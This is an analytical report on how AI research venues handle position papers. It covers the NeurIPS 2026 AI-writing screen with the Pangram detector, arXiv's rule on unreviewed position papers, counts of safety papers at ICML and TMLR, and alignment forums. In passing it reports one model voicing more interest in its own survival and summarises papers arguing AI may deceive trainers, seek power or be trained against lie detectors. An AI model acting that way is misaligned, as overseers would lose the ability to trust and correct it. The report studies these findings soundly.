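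Yang and colleagues want the tracks to attract more papers that set new directions, but their categories don't reliably predict which papers will. They compare the 2025 papers with earlier works that changed the field's direction, and their rubric classifies none of those earlier works as proposing a new direction. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), one of these works, described five kinds of safety problem, suggested experiments for each, and shaped much of the later research on alignment. Yang and colleagues therefore put more weight on whether a paper gives others something new to build on or test, and they find few that do.

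Their findings about ratings are more encouraging for conceptual work. The 24 papers with no measurements, dataset, benchmark critique or proposed experiment averaged 6.5 out of 10, compared with about 6.2 for the others. Reviewers don't seem to have penalised authors for arguing without data. But the sample leaves out desk-rejected papers and rejected papers that authors withdrew, so it can't show whether purely verbal arguments were less likely to be accepted.

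### Changes for 2026

In 2026 NeurIPS put more emphasis on how well position papers argued for their position and less on whether it would start a discussion. Authors can support their position with reasoning, experiments or analysis of the literature, and NeurIPS welcomes methods from any discipline. Authors must be able to summarise their central claim in fewer than three sentences. They must ground claims about machine learning systems in technical research, and the urgency of a position doesn't excuse a weak argument for it.

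The NeurIPS criteria suit a paper like *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the 2019 paper on deceptive alignment, somewhat better than ICML's. NeurIPS doesn't require a call to action or a section on alternative views, and it doesn't use the word "falsifiable". It also allows nine pages, one more than ICML.

Authors also had to explain in up to 250 words why their paper belonged in the position track. NeurIPS wanted to keep out papers that recommend their authors' own method and to learn where the boundary between the tracks should lie. The explanation could help conceptual researchers, who can tell the chairs directly that their main contribution is an argument. But NeurIPS may reject a paper that clearly meets another track's criteria, and authors can't switch tracks after submitting.

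NeurIPS restored the discussion between authors and reviewers for position papers and planned to run the position paper track on the same timetable as the other tracks. Reviewers who missed their deadlines could lose access to the reviews of their own papers, even those in another track.

The chairs had also heard complaints that the 2025 track was biased against technical topics. They thought this might be because the reviewers' expertise was too narrow, so they began recruiting from a pool shared with the other tracks. This should help an author with an argument about Bayesian learning, one of the topics NeurIPS suggested. It may help a philosopher less, since the shared pool presumably consists mostly of people who write ordinary technical papers. According to Dudík, ICML kept separate reviewers for its 2026 position track, which received 743 submissions. It accepted roughly 220 of them,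 or about 30%.

### The AI-writing screen

The 2026 track had a stricter rule on AI writing than the main track. Authors could use AI in their research, but people had to write most of the paper, with AI limited to "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". Authors had to declare how they had used AI and confirm that they had followed the rule. Reviewers had to promise not to use AI to write their reviews.

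The track's chairs, Alex Lu, Seth Lazar and David Rügamer, then checked the submissions with Pangram, a commercial detector. In its default setting, Pangram divides a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. It flags any window with a probability above 0.75, and the paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged. A flagged window can also contain human writing, so a paper can score 100% even if AI didn't write every word.

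The chairs compared the position track with the NeurIPS datasets and evaluations track and with the AI ethics conference FAccT. The figures come from *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026).

| Papers | Number | Score of 50% or more | Score of 90% or more | Score of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 536 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 971 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
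| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | 996 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 | 996 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| FAccT, 2022 | 159 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FAccT, 2025 | 204 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |

The FAccT papers from 2022 predate ChatGPT, so they test whether Pangram mistakes academic argument for AI writing, and Pangram flagged hardly any of their text. FAccT's 2025 papers are a less fair comparison because they had already passed review, while the NeurIPS figures are for submissions. The datasets track is a better match, and position papers scored far higher than datasets papers in both years. The simplest explanation is that AI can write an entire essay from a one-sentence instruction, while a datasets submission also requires a dataset.

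### Why the window size mattered

A large window may contain only a little AI text, so the chairs repeated the analysis with windows of about 100 words. This lowered the share of position papers scoring 90% or more from 42.7% to 12.7%, and the share scoring 100% from 28.2% to 2.2%.

Much of that drop could come from AI-written papers that the detector no longer fully recognised. The chairs had ChatGPT write ten "position papers" from start to finish. All ten scored 100% with the default windows, but with 100-word windows only seven scored at least 90% and none scored 100%. With 50-word windows, none reached 90%. The chairs chose 100-word windows as a compromise, accepting that they would miss more AI writing so that they could locate the rest more precisely.

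The share scoring 50% or more changed much less, from 70.5% to 62.3%. The evidence that most submissions contained a lot of AI-influenced text is therefore much more robust than any estimate of how many were almost entirely AI-written.

To test how Pangram treats permitted editing, the chairs took one 100-word passage from each of ten 2022 FAccT papers. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 make changes ranging from correcting the spelling to writing new text. Pangram flagged none of the permitted edits but did flag the clearly forbidden uses. It also never flagged a passage in which AI had written the last 20% or less.

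Ten passages are too few to establish a low error rate. Even if Pangram wrongly flagged a quarter of all copy-edited passages, it would have about a 6% chance of classifying all ten correctly. The chairs acknowledged that the sample was small and set thresholds they considered conservative.

| Pangram score with 100-word windows | Other evidence | Papers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None needed | 77 | Rejected |
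| 80% or more | An author had several single-author submissions, at least one of them above the threshold, or had another desk-rejected paper | 79 | Rejected |
| 50% or more | The authors denied using AI or made no declaration | 22 | Rejected |
| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Asked for evidence |

The top three rows give the 178 desk rejections, 18.4% of submissions. The first row has only 77 papers, although 12.7% of submissions would be about 123. The chairs presumably counted the other 46 or so under another ground for rejection. The 123 papers in the last row are also 12.7% of submissions, but they are different papers.

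The chairs took action against 301 of the roughly 600 heavily flagged papers, those that scored at least 50%. The other 300 or so stayed in the track and made up almost half of the papers that faced no action. Most of their authors had presumably declared some use of AI.

### What the detector can and cannot show

There is good evidence that Pangram rarely flags writing that involved no AI. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found one false alarm among 5,000 abstracts. NeurIPS therefore probably rejected few papers written entirely without AI. The serious dispute is about papers that people wrote themselves and then had AI edit, which the rule allowed within limits.

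Estimates of this second error vary widely. For *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), Saha, Juneja and colleagues had language models polish human-written peer reviews, and Pangram labelled 3.1% of the results as AI-written. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged between 64% and 80% of human-written abstracts after light AI editing. Both experiments differ from the position track in using short texts, and the abstracts study also used a lower threshold of 0.5. The range still suggests that the result depends heavily on what people ask the AI to change, and the chairs tested only a few instructions.

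A detector's mistakes on individual windows tend to average out over a long paper if they are independent. Suppose a 5,000-word paper has 50 windows and Pangram has a 3.1% chance of wrongly flagging each polished window. On average it would flag one or two, and the paper would have almost no chance of scoring 80%. But if the mistakes come from an author's style, they may recur throughout the paper. In the most extreme case, Pangram would flag every window in 3.1% of polished papers, or about 19 out of 600. Saha and colleagues discuss the NeurIPS rejections and warn against applying their figure to whole papers, because they have no evidence on whether mistakes recur throughout a paper.

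NeurIPS had 159 FAccT papers that Pangram scored as human. The chairs could have tested the effect of AI copy-editing directly by having AI copy-edit each paper from beginning to end, then counting how many scored above 80%. Testing isolated passages can't show whether Pangram's mistakes accumulate within a paper.

The other objection is that some of NeurIPS's reasoning was circular. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, point out that when few people break a rule, even a good detector may accuse more innocent people than guilty ones. If 10 papers out of 1,000 break the rule, a detector that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of compliant papers will flag 9 guilty papers and about 20 innocent ones. If 300 break the rule, it will flag 270 guilty papers and 14 innocent ones. NeurIPS's decisions were much safer if violations were common, but its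 main evidence that they were common came from the same detector.

The FAccT control only partly addresses this objection. If Pangram flags almost no unassisted writing, the high scores in 2026 must reflect some kind of AI involvement, but they don't show how often it went beyond copy-editing.

Two of the additional grounds for rejection raise a similar problem. A paper scoring 85% would normally get a chance to appeal, but not if one of its authors had another desk-rejected paper. If Pangram had wrongly flagged that other paper because of the author's style, that mistake would be used to support another. Authors who declared no AI use also faced a lower threshold, 50%, than authors who admitted using it. The lower threshold, which affected 22 papers, is easier to defend because Pangram almost never flags unassisted writing, so a high score suggests a false declaration.

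Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia recommend that a conference decide in advance what rate of false accusations it will tolerate. NeurIPS set no such rate for whole papers and chose its window size after seeing the first results, though that change favoured authors. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia also object that detectors estimate who wrote a text, while most conferences' rules concern how people used AI. That objection is weaker here because the position track's rule was mostly about who wrote the text.

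### The chairs' defence and the appeals

Part of the chairs' defence is that reviewers can't know whether an author has checked every line of an AI-written paper, so submitting one "externalises the cost of verifying that work". The chairs also see little benefit in AI prose. They think it is often slick but can stray from what its authors meant, which matters more when the argument is the whole contribution. They concluded that authors who use AI heavily should keep records and produce them on request.

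This is a reasonable argument for asking the 123 authors for evidence, but not for denying the other 178 the same opportunity, since many of them might have had records too. NeurIPS could have saved its reviewers just as much work by holding those papers back until their authors proved their case, although the chairs would have had more appeals to read.

Authors who could appeal had until 15 June to supply a version history containing a draft from before the AI editing, the version just after the heaviest editing, and the submitted paper. They also had to show that the AI had added no substantive content and that people had checked its changes. The chairs were willing to consider equivalent evidence, which was important because the call for papers hadn't told authors to keep a version history. Researchers who have worked on a project for a long time may find it easier than most to provide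 such evidence, since they are likely to have old drafts and talks.

NeurIPS does not appear to have published how many authors appealed, how many succeeded, or how many papers the track finally accepted. Decisions were due on 24 September, but the newsletter that NeurIPS (2026) published on 8 November does not cover position papers. The appeal results would be particularly useful, because if most appeals succeeded, the 80% threshold was too low. A low success rate would be harder to interpret, since some innocent authors may have had no records to support their case.

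The screen probably also missed a lot of AI writing. In the study that found one false alarm among 5,000 abstracts, Pangram missed between 26.5% and 45.2% of AI-rewritten abstracts, depending on the field, and its performance also varied with the model used for rewriting. Researchers disagree about how well deliberate disguise works. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that fewer than 4% of AI rewrites remained detectable after they were altered to look human, but Saha and colleagues found that Pangram still labelled 92.8% of disguised AI reviews as at least partly AI-written. NeurIPS has now published its thresholds, so a determined author can check a draft against them before submitting.

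### arXiv's rule on unreviewed arguments

Until late 2025, authors could usually hope to post a position paper on arXiv while it was under review or after it had been rejected. On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced that its computer science section would take position papers and surveys only after a journal or conference had reviewed and accepted them, and authors must now supply proof. arXiv described this as stricter enforcement of existing rules, since it had never officially promised to take such papers. Its moderators had accepted some at their discretion, when the subject was of academic interest and the author was known to them.

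The reason for the rule was the volume of submissions. 404 Media quotes arXiv as saying that it received hundreds of review articles a month, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies", and that language models had made them easy to produce. The most specific complaints were about surveys, but position papers came under the same rule because they too can be written without new research results.

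Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tested arXiv's reasoning on the titles and abstracts of computer science papers, grouping position papers with surveys. For 2025, Pangram flagged 43.3% of that group as AI-generated, compared with 23.3% of other papers. A second method gave 28.2% and 18.9%. arXiv was right that AI writing was more common among surveys and position papers. But there are so many more ordinary papers that they estimate almost six times as many AI-generated papers fall outside the rule as inside it.

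The rule can still save moderators time, which was arXiv's aim, but it affects some fields much more than others. Elazar and Antoniak estimate that arXiv's Computers and Society section could lose about half of its papers and the computer vision section about 3%. These are upper limits, because papers that pass review can still appear. Elazar and Antoniak also found much higher rates of surveys and position papers in topics such as education and safety.

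An author who submitted a position paper to NeurIPS on 6 May 2026 would have waited 141 days for a decision. If NeurIPS rejected it, the next major deadline would be ICML's on 22 January 2027, and if ICML takes as long as it did in 2026, its decision would come in late April. For almost a year the author would have no arXiv version for others to cite, while a colleague with an experimental paper could post it at once. The delay in posting does help keep review double-blind.

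Some of the most influential arguments in AI safety reached readers as arXiv preprints, including *Risks from Learned Optimization* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Both organise a subject and propose research, so a moderator today might class either as a survey, a position paper or neither. An author with a similar manuscript can't be sure in advance how it would be classed.

Authors can publish on a website or forum instead, and some universities offer their own archives. The Stanford Digital Repository responded to arXiv's change by inviting Stanford authors to deposit such papers there and get a permanent identifier immediately. Independent researchers have fewer options of this kind, and a university archive doesn't offer arXiv's readership.

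arXiv has since added rules that apply to every kind of paper. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors risk a year's suspension if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they submitted unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist. Anyone can verify an invented reference, so this rule is much less likely than a detector score to punish someone who only had their English corrected. Since 1 October 2026, each person has also been limited to posting two new papers a month. According to *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers* (2026), only the person who submits a paper uses up their allowance, so a team can spread its papers among its members and a solitary author can't. Like the conferences' caps, the limit hardly affects anyone doing slow work.

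### Cheap writing and scarce readers

Reviewers could once treat fluent, well-organised prose as a rough sign of effort. Data & Society observes that on arXiv, polished writing no longer indicates effort or the merit of an argument. Readers then have to check the content itself or rely on another signal, and the easiest one is the author's name.

Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models how readers choose whether to ignore a paper, check it or trust it unchecked. An author's reputation is the probability that the author's papers are correct. Suppose using a correct result is worth 1, using a wrong one does damage of 2, and checking takes attention worth 0.2. Readers will then check papers by authors with reputations between 0.2 and 0.9, ignore those below that range and trust those above it. As writing gets easier, more papers compete for the same attention, so the attention needed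 to check each one is worth more. If it is worth 0.6, readers will check only authors between 0.6 and 0.7. They will ignore an author with a reputation of 0.5 and trust one with 0.8, although they would have checked both before.

Kuhle cites an experiment that shows how strongly authors' names can affect reviewers. Referees judged the same paper under different bylines. With only the junior co-author's name on it, 65% wanted to reject it. That share fell to 48% with no name at all, and to 23% with only the name of the other co-author, a Nobel laureate. Double-blind review protects authors against this at NeurIPS and ICML, but not if they have to publish elsewhere first because arXiv won't take the paper.

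In Kuhle's model, unknown authors benefit if AI reduces the work of checking papers faster than it reduces the work of writing them. That may already be happening for some experimental papers, since coding agents can rerun their code with little effort. An argument about future AI systems has no code to rerun, so a reviewer has to notice that a term has changed its meaning partway through or that a crucial objection is missing. A fluent AI-written paper can make both harder to spot.

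Conferences could also use AI to check arguments, but Kuhle warns that a mistaken AI referee could skew the published literature. For example, 80 of 100 careful papers on a question might reach the right answer while the referee is biased toward the wrong one. If it accepts every paper that agrees with it and a fifth of those that disagree, it will accept all 20 wrong papers and only 16 of the 80 right ones, so most of the accepted papers will be wrong. A real AI referee might be much easier to persuade. Before relying on one for position papers, a conference could test it on pairs of equally well-argued papers that reach opposite conclusions.

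## What safety research these venues have published

ICML's position-paper track and TMLR have published more papers than the other new venues, and the titles of all of them are public. ICML accepted 73 position papers in 2025, eight of them clearly about AI safety. TMLR published 1,432 papers that year, about 22 of them clearly about safety. Most of those 22 present a training method, an attack or a defence, so they are much like the papers that big conferences already accept. Safety papers that were mainly arguments, frameworks or research agendas were rare. The two venues published about ten in 2025 on a strict count and about 30 on a generous one.

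### Rules for counting titles

These counts go by titles alone. A title is clearly about safety if it names one of the following:

- the safety, alignment or honesty of AI systems
- dangerous behaviour by AI systems, or attempts to provoke it
- a catastrophe that AI might cause
- people's ability to oversee or control AI

Titles about AI governance, secure or trustworthy systems, or the inner workings of generative models are borderline, because only some of that work aims to prevent serious harm. Titles about fairness, privacy, copyright or explanations of ordinary classifiers don't count as safety research.

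A separate rule uses titles to identify work that fits badly into conferences. A paper counts as conceptual if its title indicates a definition, a framework or an argument, and as negative if its title indicates a failure, an error, a limitation or a critical study of an existing method or claim. Titles don't show how many years a project took, so the rule can't count long-horizon work.

Another reader would move some papers across these lines, which is why the borderline cases matter as much as the totals.

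### ICML's position papers

Three of the eight safety papers in dblp's list are about institutions. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* is about letting outsiders test AI systems and report flaws, *Strong Consumer Protection is an Inalienable Defense for AI Safety in the United States* is about law, and *AI Safety should prioritize the Future of Work* is about jobs. Another three are about safety research itself or the risks of a technique: *AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective*, *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* and *Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks*. One warns that systems that look up documents before answering can be dangerous when they give medical information. The last is the paper on gradual disempowerment, the only one of the 73 whose title mentions a threat to humanity as a whole.

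None of the titles is about the goals that training might give a model, which was the subject of *Risks from Learned Optimization*. The safety arguments the track published in 2025 were mostly about present-day institutions and techniques.

Eleven more titles are borderline. Four are about law and governance, such as *Democratic AI is Possible*. Three are about making AI agents accountable or trustworthy, two about security, and two about understanding generative models. Including them would raise the safety share from 11% to 26%.

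ICML doesn't seem to have made its safety papers less prominent than its other position papers. It gave talks or "spotlight" status to 24 of the 73 position papers (33%). These included two of the eight safety papers, the ones on jobs and outside testing. At the overall rate, two or three would have been chosen. The disempowerment paper was an ordinary poster. A year later, the track's top award went to Ball and Hackemann's criticism of alignment research.

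Evaluation was a more common subject than safety. Of the 73 titles, 14 contain "evaluation", "benchmark", "metric" or a close variant, and six of those papers were talks or spotlights. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that most NeurIPS position papers proposed a change to an existing practice. Complaints about a benchmark are also easy for ordinary machine learning reviewers to judge, since they have probably used it.

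The track was also fairly open to criticism of established methods. About ten titles say that a method, measure or common assumption is flawed, such as *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*. The paper closest to safety is *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, which was presented as a talk. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an input won't change a model's answer.

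A share of 11% doesn't show whether reviewers liked safety papers. For that, ICML would have to publish how many safety papers it received. If 8% of submissions were about safety, these papers did better than average, and if 20% were, they did much worse.

### A sample of TMLR

TMLR's list in ML Anthology is long enough to sample. Taking every 14th title in alphabetical order, starting with the 14th, gives 102 papers. The first 102 titles would have been a misleading sample, because the list opens with reproducibility reports and has a long run of titles beginning "A Survey". The first 102 include 17 surveys and reviews, compared with six in the evenly spaced sample.

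| | ICML position papers, 2025 | TMLR sample, 2025 | 95% interval for TMLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titles classified | 73 (all) | 102 of 1,432 | – |
| Clearly safety | 8 (11.0%) | 1 (1.0%) | 0.02% to 5.3% |
| Clearly or possibly safety | 19 (26.0%) | 5 (4.9%) | 1.6% to 11.1% |
| Conceptual or negative, on any subject | 73 (100%) | 6 (5.9%) | 2.2% to 12.4% |
| Clearly safety, and conceptual or negative | 8 (11.0%) | 0 | 0% to 3.6% |

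The intervals assume the sample is random. If more than 5.3% of TMLR's titles were clearly about safety, a random sample of 102 would contain one or none less than 2.5% of the time. ICML's figures need no interval because they cover the whole list. Its figure for conceptual or negative work is 100% because the track requires every paper to argue for a position, and it doesn't measure how well the papers do this.

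*Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift* is the only clear safety paper in the sample. It is a conventional technical paper on alignment. Judging by its title, it offers a method for the common problem that people use a model differently from how its developers expected.

Whether the four borderline papers count as safety research depends on the rules used to classify them. Two are about data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from. That could be a serious danger or an ordinary engineering problem. A third, *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, re-examines the study of competing mechanisms that Wiegman et al. also checked. TMLR published three papers on that study in 2025. The fourth is *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, whose 33 authors discuss how similarly different minds and machines represent the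 world. That might help people understand and control AI, but it isn't alignment in the safety sense.

Six papers in the sample are conceptual or negative. Besides *Getting Aligned* and *Tracing Facts*, the six are an argument for a particular way of scoring classifiers, a paper on errors in a statistical method, and two critical studies of popular ways of prompting language models. Five more might qualify, including two reproducibility studies whose titles don't give the outcome. So TMLR publishes this kind of work, as expected from its criteria, but such work is a small part of the journal and seldom about safety.

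### Checking the sample against the whole list

One paper in 102 is too little for a reliable estimate. Judging by title alone, about 22 of all 1,432 papers, or 1.5%, are clearly about safety, which is well inside the sample's interval. The sample's count also depended heavily on luck, since starting from a different one of the first 14 titles would have found anywhere from none to five clear safety papers.

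The sample also happened to jump from the 952nd title to the 966th, so it missed three of the most relevant papers on the list. These are *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (953rd), *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (954th) and *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models* (955th).

The 22 clear cases fall into four groups.

| Subject | Papers | Example |
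|---|---|---|
| Training models to follow human preferences | 9 | *Unified Preference Optimization* |
| Attacks on language models, and defences | 7 | *SmoothLLM* |
| Studies of honesty, harmful behaviour or cultural safety | 4 | *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* |
| Oversight and shutdown | 2 | *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* |

Sixteen of the 22 papers are in the top two rows, and nearly all of those describe a method that an author could test against competing methods on a benchmark. Only two have titles that suggest a mainly conceptual paper. One is the threat model for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The other, *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, is about how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check.

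The rules are strict, though, and put *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* in the borderline group, even though most people in the field would call it safety research. Several other borderline papers are also conceptual, including *Infrastructure for AI Agents* and *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*. TMLR has therefore published some research agendas, which organise a subject and propose what to do next. Earlier volumes contain two more, one on the limitations of learning from human feedback and one on foundational challenges in making language models safe. These papers resemble surveys, which TMLR explicitly welcomes, and a reviewer can check much of their content against the literature they cite.

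Many of these agendas also have unusually long author lists. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* has 29 authors and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* has 33, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field. Once the names are public, a reviewer who doubts that such a paper will interest anyone can see that it already interests about 30 specialists. A doctoral student with an unfamiliar argument has no such support, so these acceptances are weak evidence of how the student would fare.

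A few people co-wrote much of the safety work. Stephen Casper, a safety researcher, co-wrote five papers on the 2025 list: the two on open problems, two on a training method called latent adversarial training, and one on testing models by tampering with them. Alan Chan co-wrote the agenda on technical governance, an ICML position paper on how people can delegate authority to agents, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. Some safety researchers have adopted the new venues, but they publish a lot and would probably have published elsewhere if these venues had not existed.

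### What titles hide

A keyword search would have given a much less accurate count. Nearly 40 TMLR titles contain some form of the word "align", but only about 11 use it to mean making language models or AI agents behave as people want. The others are about matching images to text, brain scans to models, or one dataset to another. One paper in the sample, *Distributionally Robust Alignment for Medical Federated Vision-Language Pre-Training Under Data Heterogeneity*, sounds a little like safety research but is about medical images.

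Some safety research also can't be identified from its title. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* is about models that do worse when they reason for longer, but it also reports that longer reasoning led one model to express more interest in its own survival. The sample missed this paper, which is 685th on the list, and took the 686th instead.

If half of TMLR's safety papers had titles like that, the true number would be about 44, or 3%. Reading the abstracts would catch many of them, but authors often mention safety in an abstract to explain why their method matters, even if they would have done the same work without that reason. For a better count, two people would read each paper independently and report how often they disagreed.

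How long the research took is the hardest thing to judge, because the time between a preprint and its publication only measures how long the authors waited. A team could spend four years on a theory and publish it ten weeks after the preprint. To identify long-horizon work, someone would have to ask the authors when they started.

### How gradual disempowerment reached ICML

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argued that people could lose control to AI without any sudden takeover. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and for the thinking that keeps institutions running. As AI takes over that work, these systems need people less. Each step might look like an ordinary improvement in efficiency, but people could end up with little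 influence over any of these systems.

The six authors posted the paper on arXiv on 28 January 2025 and revised it the next day. ICML published it at its 2025 meeting, which opened on 13 July, 166 days after the preprint appeared. That is quick for machine learning, and anyone could read the preprint in the meantime.

ICML's version is 11 pages long, including references, and has a different title. The preprint's subtitle was "Systemic Existential Risks from Incremental AI Development". The published title, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, makes a claim instead of naming a subject. This change probably came from ICML's rule on titles, not from a reviewer. It makes the paper sound more certain, although the claim in the ICML abstract is still that AI "can" weaken human influence.

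The dates show that the track was not necessary for the paper to exist or find readers. The track may still have helped, because ICML submissions are also due in late January and the authors may have written with that deadline in mind. Publication in the conference proceedings may also have made it easier for some of them to justify the time to an employer or funder.

The authors might have needed the track more if they had written the same paper a year later, after arXiv stopped taking unreviewed position papers in computer science. They had posted it in arXiv's Computers and Society section, one of the sections most affected. The rule has therefore made position tracks more valuable to authors.

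### A slower route, and two through the main track

*The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* took much longer to reach a journal. It is borderline safety research, and it mainly offers a framework for measuring how much AI companies disclose. At least 14 months passed between the October 2023 preprint and publication in TMLR, which lists the paper under 2025. TMLR also published the 2024 edition of the index in 2025. Review at TMLR takes a median of about three months, so it is unlikely to explain the whole delay. The authors may have submitted late or tried elsewhere first.

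That is a long time for an index of what companies disclose, because the companies may change their practices before the journal version appears. The preprint met the urgent need to inform people, and journal publication added peer review and, eventually, a place at NeurIPS 2026.

Existing venues have accepted some conceptual safety papers. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, is largely an argument that future AI systems might learn to deceive the people who train them, develop goals that people did not intend, and seek power to pursue those goals. ICLR accepted it in the main track in 2024.

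The paper connects each step of its argument to how developers already train models and to published experiments, so a machine learning reviewer could judge a good part of it with ordinary expertise. An argument that relied on decision theory or philosophy might have been harder to get accepted. One acceptance also doesn't show how many similar papers the main track rejected.

These venues have also accepted negative results, such as *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* at ICML 2025. They accept experimental work on alignment even more readily. Agarwal and colleagues announced that *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a study of training language models against lie detectors, had received a main-track honourable mention at ICML 2026.

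### Would the main track have taken them?

An accepted paper needed its new venue only if no other suitable venue would have published it. Nobody can observe that directly, and it could completely change what the counts mean.

Suppose the eight safety papers in ICML's position track had been submitted to main tracks instead, at up to three conferences each. If each attempt had a 27% chance of acceptance, about the usual rate at ICML, 61% of the papers (1 − 0.73^3), or about five, would eventually have got in. The position track would then have added only about three. If main-track reviewers accepted such papers just 5% of the time, 14%, or about one paper, would have got in, and the position track would have added about seven.

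Both calculations assume that each attempt is independent. Reviewers at different conferences may share a dislike of papers without experiments, in which case resubmitting would help less. But authors could have added an experiment to satisfy reviewers. The paper would then have appeared in the main track, perhaps with a worse argument and after a few months of unnecessary work.

Publication records don't help much with this, because a conference's proceedings list the papers it accepted but not where they had been submitted before. Some organisers collect information that would help, and they could report it without naming anyone. SaTML's chairs receive the earlier reviews of resubmitted papers, so they could count how many of the papers they accepted had been rejected from a main track. The NeurIPS chairs could summarise authors' explanations of why their papers belonged in the position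 track.

In 2024 ICML had a position track and NeurIPS did not yet, which allows a rough test of whether the new track published additional safety papers or ones the main track would have published anyway. Suppose each main track published ten argument-driven safety papers in 2023. If ICML's main track published four in 2024 while NeurIPS's still published ten, about six of the papers in ICML's position track had probably moved there from the main track. If ICML's main track also stayed at ten, the position track was probably publishing papers that would otherwise have appeared elsewhere or not at all. With numbers this small, a difference of two or three papers could easily be chance, and finding the papers would require classifying several thousand main-track papers.

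Counting papers misses any improvement to those that would otherwise have been published elsewhere. Reviewers in a position track are supposed to judge the argument, so the authors may have received more useful comments, or kept an objection they would otherwise have cut to make room for a table of results.

### Papers that nobody wrote

The old system's largest effect may have been to keep some research from ever starting. For example, a doctoral student might have two ideas. One is a faster way to train a safety classifier, which should take four months and could go to any of the big conferences. The other is an argument that a common approach to oversight can't work for very capable systems. Developing it might take two years, and it might turn out to be wrong. The student's supervisor recommends the classifier, and the student agrees.

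The second paper was never written, so no conference can reject it, and it doesn't count in any acceptance rate or appear in any list of preprints. If thousands of students made the same choice, conferences could truthfully report that they rejected very few long arguments about oversight.

This also makes it hard to interpret the small number of safety arguments in the new venues. Ten papers in a year could mean that few people want to write them, in which case opening more tracks would achieve little. It could also mean that many people want to but don't believe a position paper or a TMLR paper will get them a job, in which case the problem is with hiring committees and funders.

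Some abandoned projects leave a trace, such as a workshop abstract, a forum post or a grant application. Researchers could use these to find the authors and ask why they stopped. They could also ask doctoral students at the start of their studies which projects they are considering, then check on those projects four years later. Asking only at the end would be less reliable, since people tend to remember the ideas they dropped as worse than they seemed at the time.

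A venue can also lead people to write papers that nobody needed. Many of the AI-influenced submissions to NeurIPS's 2026 position track probably wouldn't exist without the track. So even if we could prove that a venue led people to write more arguments, someone would still have to read them to find out whether they were any good.

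## The Alignment Journal and review on safety forums

Safety researchers have long posted conceptual work on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where other users criticise it in the comments. Some of these posts contain arguments that never became papers. In 2026 two researchers founded the Alignment Journal to give such conceptual work formal peer review. It opened to all authors in October, with four papers under review and no published papers on its homepage.

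### Review by comment

The Alignment Forum launched in October 2018 as the successor to the Agent Foundations Forum, according to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *AI Alignment Forum*. The entry quotes the founders, who wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or journal. They chose a forum because they expected it to allow much faster and more comprehensive peer review.

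Researchers used the Alignment Forum heavily. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) collected 2,138 posts from it and 707 arXiv papers. Someone who read only papers would have missed a lot of the discussion, though the forum did not necessarily hold three times as much research, since many posts are much shorter than a paper.

A popular forum post can get more scrutiny than a conference paper. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger argued that today's language models are mostly well aligned but said he was still very worried about future ones. He wrote it for colleagues at Anthropic about a month before posting it, and he thanks 19 people for discussing it or commenting on it. The post has 100 comments on LessWrong, whereas ICML aims for four reviews per paper.

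However, nobody has to read a forum post, and an author without Hubinger's reputation may get no useful comments. In *Q Home's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2022, a user complained in 2026 that too few people discuss alignment ideas that depart from current methods, and proposed that LessWrong pay people to discuss them.

Forum posts also lack a fixed version. An author can rewrite a post after others criticise it, so a reader who follows a citation may find a different argument from the one cited. Few universities give credit for posts, and even fewer do for comments, so someone who spends two days finding the flaw in an argument usually earns only upvotes.

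LessWrong has run a yearly review of older posts since 2019. Each winter, users nominate posts from the previous calendar year, write about how well they have held up, and vote for the best. A prediction market gave Hubinger's post a 25% chance of reaching the top fifty for 2025. Voters have had a year to see which posts mattered, whereas conference reviewers have to guess. But the review comes too late to help an author improve the original post, and a careful post that nobody noticed at first may not get nominated.

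### From announcement to open submissions

Jess Riedel of NTT Research, a corporate research laboratory, and Dan MacKinlay, formerly of Australia's national science agency, announced the Alignment Journal in early 2026. They wanted papers that needed more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but did not suit a machine learning conference. ODYSSEY, the 2025 meeting in the ILIAD series of alignment conferences, had tried paid review, and they could draw on that experience.

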